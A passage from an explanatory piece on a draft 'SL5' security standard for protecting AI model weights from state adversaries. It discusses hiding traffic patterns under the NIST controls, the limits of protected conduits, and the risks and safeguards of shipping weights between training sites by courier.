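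The SL5 draft does not tell operators to hide the pattern of the traffic that remains. The draft builds on NIST's catalog of security controls, in which SC-8(4) calls on an organization to conceal or randomize its communication patterns, such as how often and how much it sends, unless it has other physical protections. The draft adopts the neighboring SC-8(1), on encryption in transit, and SC-8(5), on protected distribution systems, but not SC-8(4). An operator could therefore install both encryptors as the draft requires and still let a host state see when its sites are busy.

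The omission does not mean that the task force rejected the idea, because the draft covers only part of what SL5 will require, and later versions are to build on existing government frameworks. NIST also treats a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with alarms, as an acceptable alternative to concealing the traffic pattern. The draft requires such conduits for all enclave traffic that leaves the secured area, even when it is encrypted. A conduit can protect a cable between neighboring buildings, but it cannot run along a foreign carrier's national network and across an ocean, where the host state would be watching.

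One of the main open questions in the task force's draft is whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance links against state adversaries, even with several validated encryptors in series. The task force does not specify which failure it fears most. If such links can't be adequately secured, it expects the rule on physical media to severely limit or prevent training across distant sites.

### Carrying the weights by courier

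Delivering a hundred 20-terabyte drives in a day moves as much data as a line running at 185 gigabits a second, but the wait between deliveries is a problem. The SL5 draft suggests, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which distant sites synchronize their gradients once a day by courier. At 6.2 seconds a step, a day contains about 14,000 steps, while the estimate for a loosely connected Llama run assumed an exchange every 100 steps. Nobody is known to have trained a large model with exchanges so far apart.

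Couriers also have to pass through the host state's customs, where officers can inspect, copy, delay or keep the drives. In August 2013 British police held David Miranda, the partner of the journalist Glenn Greenwald, for nearly nine hours at Heathrow Airport and seized drives holding encrypted Snowden documents. Officials later said he also had a handwritten password for one of the files. Agencies can tamper with shipments too. NSA documents published in 2014 describe agency staff diverting network equipment on its way to customers, installing surveillance implants and sending the boxes on. On this view, a company that switches from the cable to a courier only replaces one chance for the host state to get the data with another, and has to declare the shipment to customs.

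A courier doesn't need the key. If each delivery is encrypted using a fresh key pair, as for a transfer over the cable, neither the courier nor a customs officer can read the drives. The sender can fill the space around the model on every drive with random data and dispatch the same number of drives on a fixed schedule, so an observer can't infer the model's size or when it was sent. If someone alters the weights, the authentication check fails. Staff at the destination can read the drives on an isolated machine and then destroy the drives, which limits the damage a hidden implant could do.

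With these precautions, a copied drive is no more useful to the state than a copied transmission, and copying it is riskier. Customs officers have to handle each shipment, which isn't necessary with a splitter, and the operator will notice if drives arrive late, with broken seals, or not at all. For a few large transfers a year, the courier therefore seems safer than an unpadded wavelength. Its advantage over a well-padded link with two independent encryptors is smaller, mainly that it makes undetected bulk recording harder.

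Sending the weights by courier does not protect them once they are in the building, and the host state can refuse to let the drives in. A friendly government could carry the drives in its diplomatic bag, which the 1961 Vienna Convention bars the host from opening or detaining. But the bag may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use, and a private company's model would not ordinarily qualify.
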